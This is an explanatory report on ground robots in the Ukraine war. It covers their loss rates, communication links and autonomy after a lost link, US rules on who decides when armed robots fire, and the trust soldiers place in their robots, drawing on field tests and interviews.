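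The higher rate can't be typical. At four missions per robot, the 203,019 successful missions from January to November 2026 would have used up about 50,000 robots, more than twice as many as the defence ministry had contracted by July. Units may have had older robots or bought others themselves, but probably not enough to make up the difference. Many missions must take place on routes where robots last longer.

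Bidochko lists mines, small attack drones, gunfire, broken communications and difficult terrain as frequent causes of loss, but does not say how many losses each one causes. The causes also overlap. If an undamaged robot loses its link and stops in a field, a drone may then destroy it, and the crew could attribute the loss to either cause.

Sending many robots doesn't guarantee that some will get through. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault that Russian drones defeated. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukraine's forces destroyed or knocked out more than 500 Russian ground robots in August 2026. That is at least 16 a day. Vivdych reports Ukraine's claim that such losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs. But a loss rate can't be calculated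 without knowing how many missions the Russian robots drove.

### Keeping contact

Crews reduce the risk of a lost link by giving the signal a better path or a second one. They can use a relay, a radio that passes messages on, mounted on a mast, in a drone or on another robot that stops part of the way along the route. Placing the relay 100 metres up extends the 8-kilometre horizon in the earlier example to about 38 kilometres. However, a relay adds another device that can break, run out of power or attract fire.

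Most hills don't block a satellite link because the signal comes from above. Thick tree cover still can, and a robot lying on its side may have its antenna pointing at the ground. A fibre-optic cable carries a clear picture without a radio signal, so jamming doesn't affect it. However, the robot has to lay the cable behind it, and a sharp branch, a passing vehicle or the robot's own tracks may cut it. Retracing its path is especially awkward for the robot because the cable is lying there.

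Several links are much safer than one, as long as they fail for different reasons. If two links each fail independently 10 percent of the time, both are down only 1 percent of the time. If the same trees block both, or both draw on the same damaged power supply, the second link adds little.

A link can also fail because of a decision made far from the front. On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian soldiers began reporting restrictions on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Ukraine's defence ministry said the next morning that Starshield was working again, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026). The Pentagon funds the network and Elon Musk's SpaceX runs it, as PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine’s battlefield operations* (2026) explains. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says SpaceX acted at the White House's request, but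 Musk and the White House denied responsibility.

The restrictions mainly threatened fast drones. Altman (2026), in *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink*, describes the problem as a reduction in how fast weapons using Starlink can operate. A supply robot moving at a jogging pace might not have been affected, but a full shutdown would affect it as much as any aerial drone. Altman adds that the alternatives have massive drawbacks. Meanwhile, Amir (2026), in *Ukraine's army is turning Humvees into remote-controlled vehicles connected by Starlink*, reports that Ukraine is becoming more dependent on the network by converting Humvees to be driven remotely over it.

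Partial self-driving makes short losses of the link matter less. At eight kilometres an hour, a robot covers about 130 metres in a minute, so if its software can follow a track for that minute, many lost links are only a brief inconvenience. A pre-scanned route like the Lava regiment's can extend that distance to kilometres.

### Going on alone

The longer a robot can continue without a link, the less losing the link matters to the mission, but the longer nobody can correct the robot. Its orders may become wrong after it has left. For example, the soldiers it is supplying might withdraw, or a drone might drop mines on the road ahead. The crew would know this but be unable to send it new orders.

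Suppose self-driving software needs a correction once every 5 kilometres on average. The formula used for breakdowns, with distance in place of time, gives about a 10 percent chance that it needs one during a 500-metre gap and a 63 percent chance during a 5-kilometre gap. Continuing is therefore much less risky for short gaps than for long ones, although not every missed correction destroys a robot.

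Better software would improve these odds and probably also change where commanders send robots. A unit that used to avoid a valley with no signal might start sending robots through it every night. The robots would then complete more missions but spend more of their time beyond anyone's control, and a software fault could go uncorrected on every run.

A crew can limit this by deciding in advance how far the robot may go without contact and where it must stop. The crew might let it travel 500 metres on the scanned track but not move at all within sight of friendly soldiers, who could mistake it for an enemy robot or be standing in its way. If the robot carries a gun, the crew also has to decide what the weapon may do while contact is lost.

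## Armed robots: who decides to fire

An armed robot that loses its link may have a target in view when nobody can approve or cancel a shot. Its next action then depends on which decisions people had reserved for themselves.

### Driving, finding, approving and firing

Using an armed robot involves at least four jobs, and designers can automate each one separately:

| Job | By hand | Partly automated | Fully automated |
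| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | An operator steers | The robot follows waypoints that the operator set | The robot finds its own way |
| Finding a target | A gunner searches the camera picture | Software marks warm or moving objects | Software identifies and tracks the target |
| Approving an attack | A person chooses the target | Software proposes a target, and a person accepts or vetoes it | Nobody considers the particular target |
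| Firing | A gunner aims and fires | Software keeps the gun on the target, and a gunner fires | Software aims and picks the moment |

A robot could drive itself for 20 kilometres but leave the other three jobs to a gunner. A gun on a fixed mount could find and shoot at targets by itself. The fixed gun raises the harder questions, although the driving robot looks more advanced.

### Three categories in US policy

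The usual definitions of autonomy in weapons come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. They depend on who selects the target, not on whether the vehicle drives itself. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, even self-driving ones.

| Category | Definition | A robot guarding a track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Once activated, it should engage only targets that an operator has selected | Software points out a figure, a soldier selects it, and software aims and fires |
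| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator | Software picks a figure and fires |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | An autonomous system whose operator can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage | Software picks a figure and fires unless a soldier stops it |

An operator-supervised system is therefore a kind of autonomous weapon. A gun that a soldier aims and fires by remote control is at most semi-autonomous.

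In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find targets, rank them, aim, and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A soldier who accepts every suggestion after a half-second glance arguably still meets that condition. Experiments by Manzey's group showed that people can accept a wrong suggestion even after checking it, so a button press is weak evidence that the operator exercised judgement.

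Operators can also select a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. If a soldier tells a robot to fire at anyone who enters a treeline, the soldier has selected a general class, so the robot that carries out the order is an autonomous weapon.

The definition also settles most of the lost-link question. A semi-autonomous robot that loses contact may finish attacking the target its operator selected, but may not pick another. If it can't finish within the time and area its operator intended, it has to break off or get more input from the operator, and without a link it can only break off.

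Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when to use force. It doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. It also requires that trained operators be able to understand the control unit easily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off.

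Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some defensive systems that fire only at equipment, including operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely driven or self-driving vehicles. A robot that automatically shot down drones attacking it could therefore skip these approvals, but one that automatically shot at soldiers could not.

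### Whether the 2023 text still applies

The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no replacement seems to have become public. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to US policy, though it may soon be replaced.

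The two articles disagree about how much needs to change. Just Security argues for tightening the existing definitions, because people often confuse the categories. CSIS argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike, as a weapon system. That would matter for ground robots if the software that finds targets runs on a server far from the gun. An inspector who examined only the robot would see a remote-controlled weapon and miss most of the automation.

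There is even less agreement outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service notes that international talks have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries use definitions similar to the American one, but that they differ in detail and scope. China publicly supported a ban in 2018, but based it on criteria that Hepworth's group considers technologically and logically implausible.

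The UN's expert group on these weapons used to discuss "meaningful human control". It now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is close to the American wording. Governments can accept the new phrase more easily, partly because it leaves open who decides what suits the context.

### A gun that moved by itself

Requiring a person to decide when to fire does little good if the gun can move without a command. In 2007, the US Army sent three armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq. Each was a TALON bomb-disposal robot fitted with a machine gun that a soldier controlled remotely. In April 2008, Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground-vehicle programmes, told a conference that a gun had started to move when nobody intended it to. Nobody was hurt, but press reports soon claimed that the Army had withdrawn the robots because of the incident.

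The office that managed the programme replied that SWORDS was still in Iraq. It acknowledged three uncommanded movements but said all three happened before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a motor overheated and shut down during a long test on a steep slope, and the robot slid back. The manufacturer then added backup wiring and doubled the soldering.

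The office had an interest in defending its robot, but its account is specific, and it fits Fahey's remark if Fahey was describing the earlier tests. None of the three faults involved a decision made by software. A bad wire can make an entirely remote-controlled robot swing its gun towards friendly troops, even if a careful soldier approves every shot. Directive 3000.09 now requires designers to guard against malfunctions, jamming and human error as well as coding errors.

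### An operator and a gunner at Fort Carson

In 2020, the US Army later tested a larger arrangement at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which soldiers controlled armed Robotic Combat Vehicles from inside modified armoured vehicles called Mission Enabling Technology Demonstrators (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*). Eight soldiers trained as robot operators and gunners, enough for four crews of two, and four more crewed two control vehicles. In total, that is three soldiers for each robot crew, not counting mechanics.

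The division of labour kept driving and shooting apart. The operator handled the robot's movement and could use its self-driving mode, while the gunner worked the weapon and did not use that mode. After practising in simulation and then on the real vehicles, the four robot crews took part in live-fire gunnery, scored by the Army's standards for crewed vehicles. Evaluators timed how quickly each crew dealt with its targets. A crew needed at least 70 points out of 100 to qualify in an engagement:

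| Engagement | Crew 3 | Crew 4 | Crew 6 | Crew 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Second | 89 | 100 | 85 | 5 |
| Third | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Fourth | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Fifth | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sixth | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Seventh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 689 | 600 | 685 | 299 |

(The paper prints 684 for Crew 3, but the seven scores add up to 689, and the paper's overall average fits that total.)

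The crews qualified in 23 of 28 engagements. Crew 7, the least experienced, accounted for four of the five failures. It was slow to identify targets and then took too long to hit them. The second engagement was the only one in which the crews attacked instead of defending, and the only one in which Crews 3 and 6 lost points. One attack in seven engagements is little evidence of how well the crews would attack.

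The soldiers nevertheless had little confidence in the machines. The table gives the robot crews' average ratings:

| | Operators | Gunners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the cameras and related systems (0 to 100) | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| The robot is intelligent (1 to 7) | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| The robot is safe (1 to 7) | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| The robot is trustworthy (1 to 7) | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| The robot is capable of autonomy (1 to 7) | 1.43 | 2.00 |
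| Opinion of the robot and its technology in gunnery (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.34 |

Every rating of the robot itself was below the neutral score of 4. The soldiers in the control vehicles trusted the camera systems about as much as the gunners did, but they gave lower gunnery ratings than either member of the robot crews, probably because they had little to do with the robots during the shooting. There were so few soldiers, and their answers varied so much, that small differences between the groups mean very little.

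The soldiers could score well despite low trust because they did many of the tasks by hand. Even after substantial training, they were slow to take up the new technology because the displays had technical faults, the robots often gave no clear sign of what had gone wrong, and safety limits kept the robots slow in self-driving mode. The gunners gave the robot's autonomy a low rating without having used its self-driving mode. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators' opinions may have influenced the gunners.

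Recordings of four runs indicate that much of the work was finding targets. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", usually made up 6 to 8 percent of what the crews said, compared with about 2.7 percent of ordinary language. In the lowest-scoring run, the share was about 4 percent. Crews that talk more about what they see may find targets sooner, or crews that can't find targets may have less to talk about.

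The experiment has a large gap as a test of who should decide to fire. The main reason to have a person there is to hold fire when that is correct, but the published scores don't show how often crews did so. They reward speed against targets the crews were supposed to hit.

### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

Ukraine has much more experience with armed robots in combat. Mykola Zinkevych, the commander of a unit now called NC13, told Tucha (2026) in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* that the unit held a position for 45 days in 2025 with a single robot carrying a machine gun. *Ukraine fields army of robots as Russia falls back on horses* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that soldiers operated the robot from cover and used its thermal camera to find attackers in the dark. Controlling the weapon remotely kept the soldiers out of danger, but it also required someone to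 stay alert at a screen for up to 1,080 hours, which people do badly.

Reports of a much bigger operation appeared in early November 2026. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* traces the details to Russian Telegram channels, which reported 28 robots from Ukraine's Third Army Corps. Twenty carried grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, and eight carried explosives to detonate at Russian positions. No Ukrainian infantry took part. 24 Канал reports that crews controlled the machines remotely, so people apparently both drove them and decided whether to fire.

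Neither report gives the number of operators or explains who had the authority to approve an attack. Giving each machine an operator and a gunner, as at Fort Carson, would have taken 40 people just for the 20 robots with launchers. If one soldier did both jobs, that soldier had to steer under fire while judging what to shoot at.

The Russian channels said that their forces repelled the assault. According to 24 Канал, they credited small attack drones and munitions dropped from the air. Axe also concludes that the Russian drones won. The Russians had an interest in claiming success, and nobody has published a count of how many robots fired or got through. But their account is plausible, because drones are already a major danger to ground robots, and these robots had no soldiers nearby to protect them.

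This was not the first assault to use only robots, although 24 Канал calls it the first in history. The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* describes one near Lyptsi that the Khartiia brigade announced in December 2024. Another followed in July 2025, when Zinkevych's unit took prisoners.

If the Russian account is right, the assault failed because the robots couldn't survive the drones, not because people were too slow to approve shots at Russian positions. A gun that shot down drones automatically would address that problem more directly than one that chose its own human targets, and is the kind of weapon the US directive exempts from senior review.

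### Control of each attack, or command

Supporters of meaningful human control want a person to make a real decision about each use of force. That person should know what the target is and what is around it, and have time to refuse. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. Both judgements depend on circumstances that can change within a minute. Human control also means that a particular person has to answer for an attack that turns out to be wrong.

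Hepworth and colleagues think this demands too much detailed supervision because it assumes that machines have little autonomy and people manage every step. As each soldier gets more robots, and the robots get more freedom to act, the human role moves from control to command. They propose "meaningful human command", based on how many Western armies already direct human subordinates. A commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the limits, and remains responsible for the result, while subordinates decide how to carry out the task.

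This has clear advantages when the link is poor. An officer can't approve every shot by a platoon behind a hill, and armies don't regard that platoon as out of control. Good limits can also rule out whole categories of mistake before anyone is tired or under attack.

The comparison with a human subordinate has important limits, though, because a robot can't face a court and can notice only what its designers prepared it to notice. A human can notice that an order no longer makes sense and can refuse an unlawful one. Hepworth's group accepts part of this, marking several principles of this style of command as only partly applicable to machines. This style of command also depends on trust in a subordinate's competence, and operators at Fort Carson rated their robots 1.57 out of 7 for trustworthiness. Those robots were early prototypes, so better machines could still earn more trust.

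### Two seconds to veto

Suppose a robot guarding a track identifies a figure as an enemy soldier and shows a two-second countdown, after which it will fire unless its supervisor vetoes the shot. Under the assumptions in the earlier example of a robot heading for a hazard, a considered veto takes 5.4 to 8.4 seconds. Even a supervisor who vetoed every shot without assessing it would be too late, because noticing the countdown and getting the command through would take 2.4 seconds.

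This arrangement fails the standard of meaningful human control. The supervisor is present but can't make a decision, and may still get the blame for the shot. To fix this, the robot has to wait for approval, however long that takes. It will then miss some targets and sometimes lose a fight that a faster machine would have won. Approval can also become a reflex, so the supervisor needs enough time and clear enough information to refuse.

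Humans can keep meaningful command despite the two-second countdown, because the important decision came earlier, when someone chose the area, the hours and the kind of target. But the veto then adds almost nothing, so the limits have to be good enough without it. Limits such as "armed people on this track before dawn" would cover a lost friendly soldier, and an enemy soldier walking forward to surrender with a rifle still slung over one shoulder. Zinkevych's unit showed in 2025 that soldiers can surrender to a robot. A person would want to intervene in such cases, but two seconds isn't enough time.

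The same limits work much better against drones. If a robot stands in an empty field and may fire only at objects flying towards it, a mistaken shot is far less likely to kill anyone. The robot could also be destroyed while it waits for approval. Bullets that miss will land beyond the target, so the limits would also have to cover the ground behind it.

It therefore makes sense to rely on command for defence against drones and other equipment, and to require approval for each attack on people. If the target is a person and the countdown runs out without approval, the gun should not fire. This also fits the US definitions better than a veto that nobody can use in time, because they require an operator-supervised weapon to let its operator stop an attack before unacceptable damage occurs.

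## Trust between one soldier and one robot

The crews at Fort Carson performed well with armed robots they rated as untrustworthy, so soldiers' behavior with a robot can be a poor indicator of how much they trust it.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) distinguishes trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. It defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. A soldier's beliefs about a robot shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to use the robot, which leads to action if circumstances allow. A soldier may trust the self-driving mode but have no time to switch it on. Another may distrust it but use it anyway because they need to watch a drone overhead.

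Operators can rely on a machine too much or too little. Lee and See describe airline pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

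The people involved in a supply run don't share the vulnerability in the definition equally. Hornet may lose a machine, but the soldiers at the forward position may run out of water and ammunition, and a wounded soldier on the way back may die. A survey of operators would therefore question the people with the least to lose. The wounded who refuse to ride on a robot may think it as reliable as its operator does, and refuse because they have more to lose if it fails.

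A soldier's trust can also match a robot's average reliability but be wrong for each type of terrain. If a robot completes 95 percent of its runs on firm tracks and 65 percent in woodland, a soldier who expects 80 percent in both will check it too much on the tracks and too little in the woodland. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for trust that follows what a particular function can do at a particular time. A single overall score for the robot doesn't show whether a soldier's trust is specific in this way.

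### What a teleoperator trusts

A soldier who steers a robot by camera depends on several things at once:

| What the soldier trusts | What has to be true | How it can let the soldier down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine's parts | The tracks, motors, arm and battery will last | The battery dies on the way back |
| The picture | It is recent and shows the hazards that matter | A side slope looks level |
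| The link | Commands arrive in time and in order | The robot turns too late |
| The maker | The design suits the job, and the stated limits are honest | A supply robot turns out to shake a wounded passenger badly |
| The soldier's own skill | The soldier can read the picture and steer by it | The soldier oversteers and rolls the robot |

Soldiers often can't tell which of these has failed. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb disposal personnel. One described robots that would suddenly spin in circles on the way to a target, for no reason he could find. Another had lost confidence in a robot because its batteries died, or it swerved and knocked things over, whenever his team tried to use it. The spinning could have come from a motor, the radio or the controls. A soldier who blames the robot may distrust a good machine that only needed a better radio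 link.

Trust in a robot's maker is usually indirect. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the job, not because they know the particular engineer. Official approval of a robot might build trust in the same way. It probably counts for less in a unit like Ukraine's AlterEgo battalion, whose mechanics have to fix robots that left the factory unready for use.

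Lee and See sort the evidence for trust into performance (what the machine has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust that depends on only one of these tends to be fragile. For example, a technician who knows only that a robot's arm has lifted everything so far can't predict what will happen with a heavier object, but could make a decent guess if they also knew where the robot's centre of gravity is.

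### From one check to the next

What a soldier has to trust also depends on the soldier's role. The operator trusts a tool to obey, the monitor trusts the robot to behave well between glances, and the supervisor trusts it to carry out an instruction. Much of the difference lies in how far the robot travels before anyone can notice a mistake. At the Tarhan's eight kilometres an hour, the distances might look like this:

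| Role | Time between checks | Distance travelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator, with half a second of delay | 0.5 seconds | 1 metre |
| Monitor who also watches the sky | 20 seconds | 44 metres |
| Supervisor who checks at each waypoint | 10 minutes | 1.3 kilometres |

For an operator, consistency may matter more than quality. An operator can easily learn to correct for a robot that always pulls slightly to the left, but one that does so only now and then is a hazard. A monitor can tolerate more variation in the steering, as long as the robot doesn't get into trouble between checks.

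A supervisor also has to trust how the robot interprets instructions. A robot told to reach a treeline by six o'clock could follow that instruction by crossing an open field in view of the enemy. Its past performance on other routes is a poor guide to whether it will do this, so the supervisor needs to know how its software plans.

A person can trust a robot with one task and not another. A driver may trust it completely to respond to the joystick but not at all to steer itself while the driver looks at a map.

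### The driver who refuses to let go

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how people choose between automation and manual control. According to Chen and colleagues, they found that people tended to work by hand when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation, and to use the automation more when the reverse was true.

This explains why a skilled driver might refuse a self-driving mode without thinking badly of it. Suppose the driver rates their own steering at 9 out of 10 and the software at 8, while a novice rates their own steering at 4 and the software at 6. The skilled driver trusts the software more than the novice does but uses it less.

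A soldier who teleoperates a robot needs both self-confidence and trust in the robot to send it anywhere. The soldier weighs one against the other only when the robot can drive itself.

Chen and colleagues say operators should intervene when their own decision is more likely to be right than the automation's, but both probabilities are hard to judge. People often overestimate their own abilities, and research from 2006 found that they tend to abandon even a reliable aid if its few mistakes are obvious. For example, any driver can see that a robot is wrong to stop for a soft bush. The driver may remember that mistake for weeks, but blame their own last rollover on a poor camera image.

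Some people refuse to use an aid even when they know it performs better than they do. In a 2007 study by Beck and colleagues, 84 percent of participants tended not to use an automated target detector that they knew outperformed them. Chen and colleagues attribute such choices to a wish to stay in control. Showing a driver like this the software's record won't help much, because the driver already accepts that the software is better.

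The rule also falls short when drones threaten the robot, because it compares only the steering and leaves out the attention that steering by hand takes up. Suppose a skilled driver has a 2 percent chance of an accident on a run and a 10 percent chance of noticing a drone too late. If the software steers, the chance of an accident rises to 4 percent, but the driver can watch for drones, and the chance of noticing one too late falls to 6 percent. The overall chance of losing the robot is 11.8 percent by hand and 9.8 percent with the software, so the driver should let the software steer even though they steer better.

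The numbers are invented, and the result could easily be the opposite. It would be in woodland that confuses the software, or for an operator who can't see the sky in either mode. A commander therefore has reason to ask about a refusal before treating it as stubbornness.

### What makes people trust a robot

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust*, combined the available research for the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 168 articles and kept the 19 that measured trust in a robot as an outcome and gave enough data. Ten papers supplied 69 correlations. Eleven experiments supplied 47 differences between groups, which the table gives in standard deviations:

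| Factor | Average correlation with trust | Average difference in experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All factors | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| The robot | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Its performance, such as reliability | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Its other attributes, such as looks, personality and closeness | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| The environment, such as the team and the task | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 |

Performance has the largest value in both columns. A difference of 0.71 standard deviations means that if someone picked one person at random from each group, the one with the better-performing robot would report more trust about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The more modest correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in trust.

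The ranking is plausible but less secure than the table makes it look. The experimental figures for performance and for the person each come from just two studies. For the person, the paper gives results of +0.01 and −0.88, which could average −0.02 only if the second study had hardly any participants. The −0.88 may be a misprint for −0.08. If it isn't, personal differences might matter a good deal.

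Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a test of complacency towards automation caught 53 percent of its failures, while those who scored low caught 19 percent. To explain this surprising result, they suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do. An army could therefore be making a mistake if it picked the most suspicious soldiers to monitor its robots.

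A robot's purpose also seems to affect how much soldiers trust it. Hancock and colleagues mention a bomb disposal unit that named its robot "Sgt. Talon", promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the US medal for wounded soldiers. They also write that soldiers in Iraq never used the armed SWORDS robots in the field because they didn't trust them. Both robots were TALONs, so the difference in attitude may reflect their different jobs. But commanders may have kept SWORDS out of action for other reasons, so disuse alone doesn't prove that soldiers distrusted it.

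Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* reports a survey of 800 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen, in which a large majority said they would not want to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons. Few of them had probably worked with such weapons, so their answers show what soldiers think before they have that experience. Experience could make them more or less willing.

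### Trusting a robot that is out of sight

Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019), who work on robots for offshore oil rigs and wind farms, write that people generally trust remote robots less than robots close by, citing a 2008 experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues. They suggest one reason is that when contact comes and goes, a supervisor can often think of more than one explanation for what a distant robot is doing.

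Their own experiment instead tested whether giving people more control changes their trust. They gave 25 people recruited on a university campus three minutes to deal with an emergency on an imaginary oil rig. A robot assistant with an animated face passed orders to a team of remote robots. Each person did the task twice, once choosing which robots to send where and once approving the assistant's proposals.

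Trust did not differ significantly between the two versions. People who started by approving proposals did expect the assistant to make errors less often (a median of 10 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those who started by giving the orders). Hastie and colleagues conclude that handing over control at first may build trust. But this was one of 14 items on a questionnaire, and if they tested each item separately and the items were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about half the time.

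Distance also affects a soldier in more ways than it affects a volunteer on a campus. It leaves the soldier with less evidence about the robot, which should lower trust or at least make it less accurate. But it also removes the soldier from danger, and someone might well trust a robot with a machine gun more from a kilometre away than when standing next to it.

### Tools with names

Carpenter's interviews give a closer view of soldiers who work with one robot every day. In 2011, she looked for current and former military robot users through social media, emails and fliers, but found most through other participants. She met nine in person and spoke to 14 over Skype. Each answered a questionnaire and then talked for about 40 minutes. Carpenter and a colleague each labelled recurring ideas in the transcripts, then compared their results. The participants were 22 men and one woman, according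 to the University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*.

All 23 defined a robot as a tool, a machine or a mechanical system. One soldier said the whole reason for using robots was that they were expendable. Yet many also talked about robots in ways they didn't talk about their other tools. A sergeant whom Carpenter calls Brady had a TALON named Elly and coaxed her along while pulling explosives apart. Another soldier's robot was named Fido. An operator, Edison, called his robot Ed and wrote the name on its arm.

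Connor's crew slept in their truck five or six nights a week, with the robot in the aisle. The youngest member named it Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle with. After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the crew voted on names for later robots, usually choosing the names of film stars or musicians.

Whether a robot got a name depended at least as much on the people using it as on the robot itself. Jed, a Navy senior chief, had served with a young, joking team that named some of its robots and with an older team where naming never came up. Soldiers were also more likely to name a robot they had worked with for a long time.

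Jed described a rush of feelings when a bomb destroyed a robot. He was angry, partly because his team had lost a capability and he was one step closer to having to get out of the truck himself. He was also a little melancholy, and happy that it was the robot and not one of them. "Poor little fella," he added. Another participant, Ben, also felt some loss, but far less than he would if a friend were wounded. When a friend of his lost a robot in Iraq, someone put a sign next to the wreckage, written as if by the robot, asking him why he had killed it.

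Much of this grief seems to be about the soldiers' own safety. Wade looked after Fido as carefully as he looked after his teammates, because if something happened to Fido, he would have to take its place. Soldiers know that the robot is a machine and find it frustrating and unreliable, but they still sometimes treat it as something more. Carpenter calls this mixture of attitudes the Robot Accommodation Dilemma.

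### Is the robot an extension of the body?

Several of Carpenter's participants described the robot as part of themselves. David, an Army sergeant, called it an extension of his hands. Others said they could recognise who was driving a robot by the way it moved. Jed said his ideal robot would be a full human avatar that could do everything he could.

It is plausible that operators come to treat the robot as an extension of themselves. A person using a cane notices the kerb rather than the handle, and a practised operator probably thinks about where the gripper should go rather than which stick to push. Carpenter cites research from 2009 suggesting that people extend themselves more readily into robots that look less human, which would make this more likely with a tracked, one-armed machine than with a humanoid one.

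People can feel where their hand is and what it is touching, even in the dark, but a robot's operator relies mostly on a picture. Sarah, an Army specialist, described losing the connection for two or three seconds and being "turned all around again". She had learned to take a breath, turn the cameras, and work out where the robot was before starting over.

People also don't normally trust their hands in Lee and See's sense, because they have almost no doubt that a hand will close when they want it to. If a robot became part of the operator's body, the question of trusting it would hardly arise. But it arises every time the link drops or a track jams, so "extension" describes periods when teleoperation is going well better than it describes the robot itself.

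Simon, a Marine master gunnery sergeant, said that a robot is only as good as its operator. That attitude is healthy in training, but an operator who takes it literally may blame themselves for a failing radio or expect practice to overcome the robot's limits.

### What interviews can show

Interviews are good for finding things that a researcher wouldn't have thought to measure. A questionnaire asking soldiers to rate their trust from 1 to 7 would not have revealed Jed's worry about getting out of the truck. Interviews also show that the same person can call a robot a tool and mourn it within a minute, which a survey will miss if it makes people choose between the two.

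They can't show how common any of this is. Because participants recommended other participants, some of them may have shared units, jokes and stories. Carpenter also asked some of them directly whether they had named their robots and how they felt about the robot they had used the longest, and a polite person who hears that question may find a feeling to report. (Several didn't. One said that the main emotion was anger and frustration.)

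Interviews are least reliable as evidence of how people behave. Participants said that danger to a robot didn't affect their decisions, but a bomb technician has strong reasons to say so, and may believe it even if it's false. A sample this small could also miss rare behaviour. If one technician in ten had once held a robot back out of affection, a random sample of 23 would still include none of them about 9 percent of the time.

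### Tool or teammate

Many researchers and officers want robots to become teammates. In a fall 2025 article, the Buccino Leadership Institute at Seton Hall University argues that experience and "command emphasis" decide whether soldiers see a robot as a tool or a teammate. It wants leaders to tell soldiers consistently that robots are part of the team and to give them repeated, low-risk practice with the machines. It warns that without such leadership, soldiers will see robots as a burden and leave them behind.

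The case for practice is strong, but the case for telling soldiers that a robot is a teammate is weaker, because the message doesn't make the robot any more reliable. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a partner they believed was human more than a machine with the same abilities. If the word "teammate" has a similar effect, it will raise trust whether or not the robot is reliable.

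The article also lists benevolence, or whether the robot acts to support human safety, among the factors that trust depends on. A robot has no goodwill, and the equivalent in Lee and See's scheme is purpose, meaning what the designers intended the robot to do and whether the soldier is using it for that.

Carpenter's findings also count against the comparison. Her participants described their teams as families and brotherhoods, and they expected a lot of their human teammates that they didn't expect of the robots. Every member of a bomb disposal team is supposed to give an opinion before the leader decides, and after a mission the team discusses what it could have done differently. The robots took no part in either.

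Part of the dispute is over what "teammate" means. A self-driving robot should be a teammate in the sense that it and the soldier can each predict what the other will do, and designers still have a lot of work to do to achieve that. If the word means that the soldier owes the robot loyalty, soldiers are better off with a tool, because a team that can't bring itself to sacrifice a robot has lost the main reason for having one.

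### A marine who trains one robot

Daniel Yurkovich, a Marine Corps major who had commanded an infantry company, proposed a way to build trust between one marine and one robot. *This is my robot* (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020) starts from two obstacles: marines can't see how the software reaches its decisions, and robots are too expensive and need too much maintenance for daily practice. As C4ISRNET's *Robots are coming to Marine units* (2021) notes, the title echoes the Rifleman's Creed. In the creed, a marine declares a bond with one particular rifle, so an object can be personal to a marine and still be a tool.

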